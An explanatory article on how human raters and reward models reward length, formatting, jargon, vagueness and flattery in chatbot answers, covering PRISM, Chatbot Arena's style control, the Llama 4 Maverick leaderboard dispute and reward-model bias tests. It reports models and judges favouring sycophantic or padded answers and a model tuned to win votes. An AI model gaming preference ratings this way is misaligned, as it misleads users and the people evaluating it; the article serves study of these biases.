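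*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) provides the closest parallel to preference training. In one experiment, 255 people compared a good explanation directly with a bad one, much as a rater compares two answers in a preference pair. They generally chose the good explanation, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In another experiment, 322 people found longer explanations more satisfying, but length did not account for the effect of neuroscience. In a third, with 159 people, any mention of the brain worked as well as technical terms.

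### When sophistication should help an answer

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Oppenheimer's long words made a text harder to read without adding anything to it. The neuroscience added something that looked like a cause, in sentences that were easy enough to follow. Oppenheimer's participants also judged the author's intelligence, while those in the neuroscience research judged the quality of an explanation.

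If both effects carry over to chat assistants, raters should tend to reject an answer that merely swaps plain words for obscure ones, especially when they also see a plainer answer with the same content. They should tend to prefer an answer that adds impressive but irrelevant detail in readable prose, at least if they don't know the subject. An assertive tone doesn't make an answer harder to read, so Oppenheimer's results give no reason to expect raters to penalise it.

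The toner experiment suggests an exception. Someone reading a dense answer about quantum mechanics may blame the subject for the difficulty and credit the writer with mastering it. That is less likely with an answer about why salt melts ice, because the reader expects a simple explanation. Jargon may therefore lose an answer more votes on simple questions than on difficult ones. Neither line of research tested this directly, and a rater hurrying through hundreds of answers may behave differently from a student reading one page.

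### Telling raters what to reward

One remedy is to give raters better instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 people. Under its guidelines, complexity should not normally affect the ranking, but raters should mark down an answer that is much more or less complex than the prompt calls for. An answer at a child's level loses points for correctness and completeness if the prompt asked for a PhD-level one. A highly technical answer loses points for clarity if an average adult would struggle with it and a much more accessible one was possible.

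The guidelines treat length similarly. Irrelevant detail counts against clarity, and missing information counts against completeness. When annotators consider two answers tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one.

Other parts of the guidelines encourage elaboration. Annotators should generally prefer answers that are clearer because of relevant additional explanations, or more readable because of lists, tables and other formatting. The rule about ties applies only when an annotator sees no other difference, so it doesn't apply when they find the longer answer a little more informative.

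Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect of these rules, which would have required a second group of annotators to judge the same pairs without them. In the finished dataset, preferred answers were still longer than rejected ones, by 8.7% for general prompts, 10.6% for science and mathematics, 19.4% for code and 3.6% for languages other than English. The gaps might have been larger without the rules, and some of the longer answers surely deserved to win. But the rules did not prevent a strong length bias later in training. On one benchmark, a model trained with a reward model based on the English-language comparisons wrote answers almost four times as long as before.

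Another option is to ask raters to look for specific errors before they give an overall score. HelpSteer3's annotators did something similar, rating correctness and clarity before they ranked the answers. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked errors more closely when the same people had just marked those errors. The checklist may have made them take errors more seriously. But people who have just marked an answer as faulty may also lower its overall score to be consistent, and a checklist can't make them notice an error that a confident tone has led them to miss.

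## Which style features win human votes

Hosking and colleagues told models how to sound, but two much larger collections record what people preferred when models had no such instructions. PRISM is a public dataset of ratings by crowdworkers. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, and its operators use the votes to rank the models. Both can be used to estimate how much better longer or more heavily formatted answers do, but they are much weaker evidence about why.

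### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM dataset in late 2023. Participants held up to seven conversations each. In each conversation, up to four chat models answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these first answers, from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people living in 35 countries.

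Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each answer and fitted this equation:

rating = c + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂ + m + p + error

Here c is a constant for the conversation, each x is a feature, and each w is the weight on that feature. The constant m is for the model that wrote the answer, and the constant p is for the answer's position on the screen.

The constant c removes whatever the answers to one prompt have in common, such as how generously the participant scores or how long an answer the prompt needs. If a generous participant gives two answers 90 and 70 and a stern one gives them 50 and 30, both cases count the same because only the 20-point gap matters. The constant m accounts for each model's general quality. Without it, if the best models also happened to write the most, length would look valuable even if nobody cared about it.

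These are some of the weights, in rating points per standard deviation of the feature among answers to the same prompt:

| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length (logarithm of the word count) | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI language model" | −2.14 |
| Lines with lists, headings or bold type | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as breaking off mid-sentence | +1.58 |
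| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight of the twelve features. An answer that was longer than its rivals by a typical amount scored between five and six points higher, other things being equal, while the gap between the best and worst answers in a conversation was typically 52 points. The constants for model and position accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%, which left about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

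Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers sampled from the same model. Longer answers still did better, but the weight on length was only 1.84 points. Differences between models can't explain this preference, though the longer answers may also have been more useful.

The weight on length also depended on the length of the prompt. It rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, so it was smaller for short prompts. This suggests that people may reward length less on simple questions than they do on average, although short prompts are not always simple questions. But PRISM has few simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. About 60% of its conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial topic, because the instructions asked for these topics.

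The answers were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words, partly because the PRISM team had capped the length. Of these answers, 12.9% ended mid-sentence. A "long" answer here may be one full paragraph, and people who prefer that to two sentences won't necessarily prefer an essay to a paragraph. The weights also reflect the preferences of crowdworkers in short sessions with models from 2023.

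### What people ask for and what they reward

In a survey before the conversations, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities were in an AI's answers. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, being "factual and informative" 88.7, and good writing 86.8. The survey did not include length or formatting.

Afterwards, participants rated the answer they had liked best on the same qualities. They rated longer answers as slightly more factual and informative. An answer that was one standard deviation longer, compared with its rivals, scored 0.09 standard deviations higher, or 0.16 when the analysis used the answer's own length instead. The number of figures and names per 100 words, which Chen and colleagues used as a rough measure of how informative an answer was, had almost no link with this rating.

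This could mean that people take length as a sign of accuracy, as Hosking's crowdworkers seem to have done with an assertive tone. But the survey item combined accuracy with informativeness. Longer answers usually contain more information, so a participant could fairly rate one higher without believing that its claims were more often true. Nobody checked whether the longer answers were more accurate.

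Chen and colleagues next compared people's stated preferences with their revealed preferences, the ones their ratings implied. If stated preferences are accurate, someone who puts a high priority on factual answers should reward them more than other people do. Using features computed from the text, they detected no such tendency. On average over seven qualities, the weight on the matching feature rose by 0.09 points per standard deviation of stated importance, with a standard error of 0.08.

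Counting names and figures is a poor way to measure whether an answer is factual, so Chen and colleagues also described each model by how other participants had perceived its answers. With this measure, the average rose to 0.93 points, with a standard error of 0.23. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong in it. However, their stated priorities did not predict how much they would reward length.

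Complaints about length predicted it better. A rule-based search of the comments participants wrote after each conversation found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. These figures are undercounts, since an independent coder's check suggested that the search caught only about a fifth of such requests.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their votes. This held even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. Taken literally, their main estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give length almost no weight, though hardly anyone did so.

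A request for shorter answers did not predict the ratings in the conversation it referred to. One possible reason is that a person can prefer the longest answer on offer and still wish it were shorter, which a rating can't record. If the only concise answer in a set leaves out something important, a rater who likes concise answers will still choose a longer one, and that choice gives the reward model another training example that favors length.

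People also differed in how much they rewarded length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, which is an assumption of the statistical model, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. Identifying those participants is much harder. With about six conversations per person, information about the individual improved predictions of their preferred answer by at most 0.13 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.8%. A few ratings from one user are therefore not enough to correct for RLHF's tendency to favour the average preference.

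### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 within the research group LMSYS and later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site shows the models' names only after the vote, and votes that people cast after seeing the names don't count towards the ranking.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. If β_A and β_B are the scores of two models, then

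P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B)

As in reward model training, the scores are fitted to make voters' actual choices as probable as possible. A win therefore raises a model's score just as much when voters chose its answer for being long as when they chose it for being correct.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction, which it calls style control. It adds a term for each of four style features:

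P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z terms describe how the two answers differ in length, lists, headings and bold type, and each γ is a coefficient for how much voters reward that difference. For length, the starting point is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum expresses the difference relative to the total. A 20-token gap counts as only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The formula then rescales each feature so that the coefficients are comparable. Fitting the β and γ values together should remove credit for the four features from the model scores.

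Suppose that A is a concise model and B a wordy one, and that A's score is 0.15 higher after style control. If their answers had the same style, A would win with probability σ(0.15), or 53.7%. Now suppose B's answers are usually longer, so that z for length is −1. With LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249 for length, A's probability of winning is

σ(0.15 − 0.249) = σ(−0.099) ≈ 47.5%

An unadjusted leaderboard would put B above A, and a style-controlled one would put A above B.

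If model B's answers were always longer than model A's by the same amount, votes between A and B alone could not show whether voters liked B's length or something else about B. The estimate of length's effect therefore depends on each model writing longer answers in some battles than in others. If a model tends to win more often against the same opponents when its answer is the longer one, the length coefficient, which all the models share, rises.

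LMSYS fitted the formula with different sets of controls:

| Controls | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect, as in PRISM. One more unit of length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one more unit of lists raises it only to 50.8%. Without a control for length, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, which suggests that lists seemed to win votes largely because answers with lists tend to be longer. Length could also explain much of the correlation between formatting and ratings on the French site Compar:IA.

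A 56% chance may sound small, but many models on the leaderboard were nearly tied, so small advantages changed their ranks. These are the largest changes among the 20 models in LMSYS's overall comparison, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
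| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small, cheap models fell well behind larger ones, which fits the suspicion that style had hidden a difference in ability. The changes were similar on a subset of harder prompts, where Grok-2 mini fell from 5th to 13th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. But the leading model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first with or without the controls, so its lead did not depend on these features. The choice of controls can also change a model's adjusted rank considerably. Claude 3 Opus, for example, could be 8th, 10th or 14th.

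Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a separate leaderboard, also reports strong preferences for longer and more heavily formatted answers. The leaderboard adjusts its ranking for length, formatting and loading time.

### The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick

If style wins votes, developers have a reason to tune their models' style for the LMArena leaderboard. A dispute over this broke out in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's launch announcement advertised an LMArena score of 1417, but that score belonged to an "experimental chat version" rather than the version people could download (quoted in Willison, 2025).

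After questions from users, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. It said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policy and added the downloadable version to the site.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it had experimented with all sorts of versions and that the one on the leaderboard was optimised for chat. According to the article, the leaderboard did not expressly forbid customised models, and Meta had correctly labelled this one "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the score did not apply to the model it was giving away.

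The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that answers in the published battles were longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version of Maverick did much worse with voters. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that ranked it 32nd, below several older models.

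In the same month, LMArena extended style control to cover emojis and tone. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With all the controls applied, a very positive tone kept a small positive coefficient (0.029) and a neutral tone had a negative one (−0.026). Length again had a much larger coefficient (0.238). The number of emojis made almost no difference (−0.004), so the emojis in Maverick's answers probably did little by themselves to win votes. The experimental Maverick dropped in rank under these controls, which suggests that part of its success came from style.

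The dispute is the clearest public example of what tuning for votes can do to a model's rank, but it is weaker evidence because Meta didn't explain how the two versions differed. The experimental version may also have been better or worse at answering questions, and its rank doesn't show which.

Voters on a casual website may reward friendliness as well as thoroughness, and an answer can have both, though emojis and cheerfulness hardly make it sound expert. LMArena illustrates the "very positive" tone with a reply to a question about which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The reply names James Dean, then continues for more than 200 words with emojis, anecdotes, a list of tidbits and three sources. James Dean is probably wrong, because the more likely owner is William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek* and kept Dobermans.

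### When the extra words helped

In the example with models A and B, style control moved A above B. Whether this improves the ranking depends on what B's extra words were. If they restated the question and offered further help, B's advantage came from padding, and it was correct to remove it. If they supplied a step that readers needed to follow the solution, voters had good reason to prefer B, and style control wrongly lowered its score. The votes and word counts could be identical in both cases, so no regression on them can distinguish the two.

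LMSYS acknowledges this problem and notes, as a similar example, that explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better. Confounding may also run in the other direction. A model may write more when it has more relevant information, but Zhang and colleagues found that, on questions with very short answers, models wrote more when their uncertainty was higher. The length coefficient could overstate or understate how much voters reward length itself, depending on which pattern is more common.

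The formula also assumes that voters reward proportional differences in the same way at any length, so going from 20 tokens to 40 earns as much as going from 400 to 800. When the question is the capital of Australia, voters may well prefer a full sentence to a single word but dislike a page of text, and one coefficient can't show that turning point. The coefficient is also an average over coding problems, essays and casual questions, so it may be wrong for any one of them. In August 2025, for example, the leaderboard's operators noticed that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, and they returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary formula while they studied the difference.

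Style control adjusts only for the features in its formula. The 2024 controls did not include jargon, dense wording or assertiveness, so a model that wins votes by sounding sure of itself would keep that advantage in its score. Hosking and colleagues found that asking a model to sound more assertive slightly raised its quality ratings.

Randomised trials could settle some of this, and LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run them on length and formatting. A trial could show voters two versions of one answer, one with a redundant paragraph added, to measure directly how much padding helps an answer win votes. A third version, with a useful paragraph of the same length, would show whether voters can tell useful material from padding.

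### Current controls and the fact-checking of votes

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) implies that the style-controlled version is normally the default, because it records the search ranking's return to the formula without style control as an exception.

The changelog also describes two newer corrections, from May 2026. Arena had begun to turn some ordinary chats into battles between two models. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. The formula for the text, vision, search and document rankings now has a term for each of these effects, which works in the same way as the terms for style.

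Correcting for an answer's position is also easier to justify than correcting for its length. Being on the left doesn't make an answer better, so the formula can remove that advantage without losing anything of value. Removing the advantage of length could hide a real difference in quality, because a longer answer may well be better.

None of these corrections measures whether an answer is right. A style-controlled score estimates what voters would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting, and voters who miss an error in a long answer may also miss it in a short one. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the worry behind style control is that people choose an answer full of wrong information because of how it looks.

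In July 2026, Arena introduced a more direct check. It took a random sample of battles, extracted the claims that a web search could verify, and used a system of AI search agents to estimate the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle". A combined ranking weights these results at 25% and human votes at 75%. It is available on the text and search leaderboards but is off by default.

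The text sample covered about 130,000 battles and more than 1.3 million claims. Answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true, so the average answer had about 0.65 false claims.

Models' scores from human votes had only a weak positive correlation with their factuality scores, and most of the models that voters liked best lost ground as the weight on factuality increased. The correlation may be weak partly because the two scores treat length in opposite ways, so it isn't clear evidence that voters are poor judges of truth. The factuality score is an average over claims, so an answer with nine true claims out of ten gets 0.9 and loses to an answer with a single true claim, even if the longer answer is much more useful. Arena never penalises an answer for making no claims. A voter who prefers the fuller answer may be choosing sensibly, but that choice would still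 weaken the correlation.

Arena's fact-checks could also show whether scores follow factuality more closely after style control. Arena's announcement does not include this comparison, and the result would be hard to interpret. Adjusting for length helps models that write short answers, and so does averaging factuality over claims, so the adjusted scores might follow factuality more closely even if voters were no better at judging truth. A fairer test would check only the claim that answers the question, such as the name of the dog's owner.

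## Reward models that prefer jargon and vague claims

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reward models favor expert-sounding answers more than people do. They changed one style feature of an answer and recorded which version people and models chose. This isolates the effect of style, whereas votes on finished answers can't show whether people liked an answer's style or something that came with it.

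In the exercise example, the plain answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the jargon version, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". Hemodynamic homeostasis is, roughly, stable blood flow and pressure, and adipocyte lipolysis is the breakdown of fat. Few people who ask about the benefits of exercise would learn more from the jargon version.

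### Rewriting each answer twice

GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer with more jargon. But such a rewrite usually changes more than the jargon. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the method, reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is told to change. Comparing the original with the rewrite would therefore mix the effect of jargon with the effect of corrected spelling.

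Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o takes the jargon version and turns it back into plain language, and the experiment compares the two rewrites. These invented scores show why this matters:

| Version | Jargon | Typos | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Yes | No | 1.3 |
| Second rewrite | No | No | 1.4 |

Based on the two rewrites, jargon lowers the reward by 0.1. It seems to raise the reward by 0.3 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but that apparent gain came from the corrected typos.

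The method gives the right average if the rewriting model makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions, and if those changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has jargon. The first assumption is doubtful for jargon, because rewriting a technical answer in plain words can remove a fact and the reverse rewrite can add one, as the breakdown of fat in the exercise example shows.

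Vagueness is even harder to isolate. GPT-4o had to cover many aspects of the topic briefly in the vague version and the most relevant one in more depth in the specific version. Because the two answers contain different information, a preference between them is not only about style. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues about research on clarifying questions, the specific answer is ordinary prose and the vague one is a bulleted list with headings. A reward model that gives higher scores to lists could choose the vague answer for that reason alone.

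### Two measures of bias

The skew rate is the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of most human raters.

Suppose there are ten pairs, and people choose the jargon version in pairs 1 and 2, so their skew rate is 20%. A reward model that chooses jargon in pairs 1 to 5 has a skew rate of 50%. Its choices differ from people's in pairs 3, 4 and 5, so its miscalibration rate is 30%. Another reward model chooses jargon only in pairs 9 and 10. Its skew rate is 20%, the same as people's, but its choices differ from theirs in pairs 1, 2, 9 and 10, so its miscalibration rate is 40%.

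Neither measure takes account of how far apart the scores are. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 2.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each of five features. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, for example about whether modern art is just lazy, and those for vagueness were research questions about language technology. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the answers. All four were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, a public dataset from the Skywork reward-model project. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also chose between the answers.

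Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most judges were paid participants in the US and UK, who had to explain each choice in writing. The vagueness pairs answered questions about language technology that needed expertise, so three of the researchers judged them. These researchers knew what the experiment was about, which makes the human judgments of vagueness less trustworthy than the rest.

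### What people and reward models chose

These are the skew rates for people and for the reward models on average:

| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much lower than the models | About 61% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Lower than people |

People rejected the jargon version in about four out of five pairs, as Oppenheimer's experiments would predict. They also rejected the longer version in about two thirds of pairs, although longer answers tend to win on Chatbot Arena and in PRISM. This is probably because the extra length here was mostly padding. GPT-4o's instructions were to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

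The reward models chose the exaggerated version about 26 percentage points more often than people did for both length and jargon. For structure, people chose the list-heavy version as often as the reward models did, so many users may want heavy formatting, at least when they compare two answers side by side.

At 47.5%, the reward models showed almost no preference for or against jargon, which people clearly disliked. A reward model like this would not by itself push an assistant towards jargon, but it would do little to discourage jargon the assistant had picked up elsewhere. For length and vagueness, however, the reward models chose the exaggerated version more often than not.

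The miscalibration rate for jargon was above 50%. If people chose jargon in 20.9% of pairs and a model chose it in 47.5%, with no connection between their choices, they would disagree in

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49%

of pairs. So the reward models showed no sign of knowing which jargon people would accept. For structure, unconnected choices would give a rate of 19%, and the actual rate was 12.6%, so there the models did somewhat better than chance.

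Noise in the human votes accounts for part of the miscalibration. The reported agreement between raters implies that, among pairs with a clear majority, all three raters agreed about a third of the time for jargon and only about a sixth of the time for length. Three raters choosing randomly between two answers would all agree a quarter of the time, and less often if they could also vote for a tie, as these raters could. Even an excellent reward model would often disagree with such narrow majorities. But random disagreement between raters can't explain why the reward models accepted jargon more than twice as often as people did.

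LLM judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of sycophancy pairs, while people chose it in about half.

### From a weak correlation to a rule

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork training data to see where the reward models' preferences might come from. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was labelled as better 54.4% of the time. When only one had a list, it was labelled as better 65.5% of the time. They treat these labels as human choices, so people seem to have slightly preferred jargon in the training data. This is surprising because people rejected jargon in most of the controlled pairs.

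Both findings can be true, because jargon in ordinary answers comes with other qualities. Here is an invented set of 1,000 pairs in which one answer has jargon and the other doesn't:

| The answer with jargon is | Pairs | Times it wins |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 600 | 480 |
| Equally accurate | 200 | 42 |
| Less accurate | 200 | 22 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 544 |

The people in this example dislike jargon. When two answers are equally accurate, they choose the one with jargon only 21% of the time. The answer with jargon still wins 54.4% of all pairs because it is usually the more accurate one. A reward model that couldn't judge accuracy would therefore learn to add a bonus for jargon, even though a model that could judge it would learn to penalize jargon. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the bonus that best fits these wins is ln(0.544 ÷ 0.456), or about 0.18.

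That bonus is too small to matter when one answer is much better than the other. But if two answers differ only in jargon, nothing outweighs it, so the jargon version always scores higher. In this way a 54% tendency in the data can become a fixed rule. The real reward models chose jargon in only about half of the controlled pairs, so they had learned something less simple. The pattern is clearer for length. In the controlled pairs, the difference in length correlated at −0.09 with people's choices and 0.67 with the reward models'.

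This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The training labels concern different questions, some of which may have called for technical terms. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the difference could also arise because people notice a feature more when it is the only thing that separates two answers.

### Shortcuts in reward models

There is better evidence that reward models learn from whatever happens to accompany a winning answer. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on the PRISM ratings and on a second human preference dataset. They repeated the training 25 times for each dataset, leaving out some of the participants each time. Each pair of answers was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five.

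Comparing a reward model's rankings with and without training on a given pair shows which pairs it can rank by applying general rules and which it has to memorise. If it ranks a pair correctly with probability 0.9 after training on that pair, but 0.3 without training on it, the difference of 0.6 measures memorisation.

In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of these results was which chat model had written each answer. The reward models never received the chat models' names, so they must have relied on differences in how the models write. They gave high scores to the style of models that people generally liked. When people preferred an answer from an unpopular model, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on that pair. This resembles the invented example, except that the quality of the chat model takes the place of accuracy. If the better chat models also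 use more technical vocabulary, reward models can learn to score jargon highly because it appears in answers that people prefer for other reasons.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models relied more on length and complexity when scoring new pairs than when scoring pairs they had trained on. If people had chosen the shorter or simpler answer, the models mostly had to memorise that choice as an exception. In PRISM, the pairs that depended most on memorisation included some with very brief winning answers, sometimes a single word. A single word can be the best answer to a simple question. But a reward model that memorises such a case has not learned that short answers suit simple questions, so it will probably favour the longer answer to the next one.

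The reward models had only about a billion parameters, although a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results also show only associations, because Verhoeven and colleagues did not change the training data to see whether a particular shortcut would disappear.

In *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every pair that contained a list from a public preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. On 200 test pairs of answers that were identical except that one had a list, the model scored the version with the list higher 51% of the time. They then added training pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without one. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the reward model scored the list version higher in 71.5% of the test pairs. At 0.7% of the data,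 the figure was 77.5%.

This is strong evidence that labels can cause a style bias and that very few are needed. But the added examples were unusually clear, because the responses in each pair differed only in the list, and the one with the list was always preferred. In ordinary data, the response with more jargon is preferred just over half the time and the responses differ in many other ways, so a reward model would learn far less about jargon from a hundred ordinary pairs.

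The labels may not be the only cause. After Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold type, the reward model still chose bold in 57.5% of test pairs. This small preference could be due to chance or to the language model they started with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that some differences between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma survived training on more than 630,000 preferences. That experiment looked at words associated with agency and communion (roughly, personal achievement and getting along with others), so it doesn't show whether a preference for technical prose can persist in the same way.

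### Training on counterexamples

If reward models learn to prefer jargon, training them on examples in which the answer with jargon is rejected should weaken that preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a feature such as jargon and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on the preferred answer and the altered one. For jargon, they used 750 such pairs and 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

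The average miscalibration rate over the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The changes for each feature, in percentage points, were:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
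| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Results clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so the improvement did not obviously reduce quality.

For jargon, the skew rate fell to about 22%, almost the same as people's 20.9%. But the reward models still disagreed with people on at least about a third of the pairs, roughly what one would expect if people and models each accepted jargon about a fifth of the time in unrelated cases. Always choosing the plain version would have disagreed with people on only 20.9% of pairs. The training seems to have taught the reward models to reject jargon about as often as people do, but not in the same cases.

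One possible reason is that jargon appears only in the counterexamples' losing answers, so none of them shows a technical answer winning because the question needed one. They penalize jargon whether the question comes from a pharmacologist or a child. The tests also used GPT-4o rewrites made with the same instructions as the training examples, so the improvement might be smaller for naturally occurring jargon.

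The results for structure illustrate the risk of correcting a preference that was already about right. The reward models had matched people's preference for lists, and training against lists moved them about ten points below that level. There was nothing to gain from this correction, though the slight rise in miscalibration could be chance.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the models against length, jargon and vagueness together. The skew rate fell to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, while performance on RewardBench dropped by about 0.9%. The reward models still chose the longer version about 11 percentage points more often than people did.

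Correcting some biases can make another one worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model called FsfairX and a version of it that other researchers had trained to remove several biases. The later version scored the response with bold type higher in 77.5% of pairs, down from 95.5% for the original, but it scored the response with a list higher in 84% of pairs, up from 68.5%.

### When the elaborate answer is wrong

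In the counterfactual pairs, a reward model that favors style usually picks a somewhat less clear answer. A more serious problem arises if it picks an incorrect answer because of the style. *RM-Bench* tests for this with correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists.

GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which answer came from a better chat model. For general questions, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and used known solutions and software tests to find a correct and an incorrect one. They also included safety questions, where the right response may be to help or to refuse.

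For each prompt, *RM-Bench* compares three correct versions of an answer with three incorrect ones, making nine pairs. It labels the three pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style easy, the three in which the styles match normal, and the three in which the incorrect answer is more elaborate hard. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the correct answer the higher score, so random guessing would score 50%.

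In one example, a reward model scored explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct explanation scored 4.48, and an otherwise identical one that wrongly used the word "entanglement" scored 4.47. Padding the wrong answer with a closing phrase about "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" raised its score to 4.66.

These are some of the results, in percent:

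| Reward model | Year | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 64.8 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 74.4 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 92.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

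The top model of 2024 usually picked the correct answer when the styles matched, but it did slightly worse than guessing when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On hard comparisons in mathematics, its accuracy was 28.4%. SOLAR, a chat model used to score answers in the benchmark, had the opposite bias and did better when the correct answer was plainer. A preference for elaborate answers was common in 2024 but not universal.

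Scores have risen a great deal since then. The last three rows of the table come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The best of these models is only about four points less accurate when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style than it is on easy pairs. In 2024 the equivalent gap was 42 points. An LLM judge with structured evaluation instructions can also do well. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% with Qwen3.5-27B.

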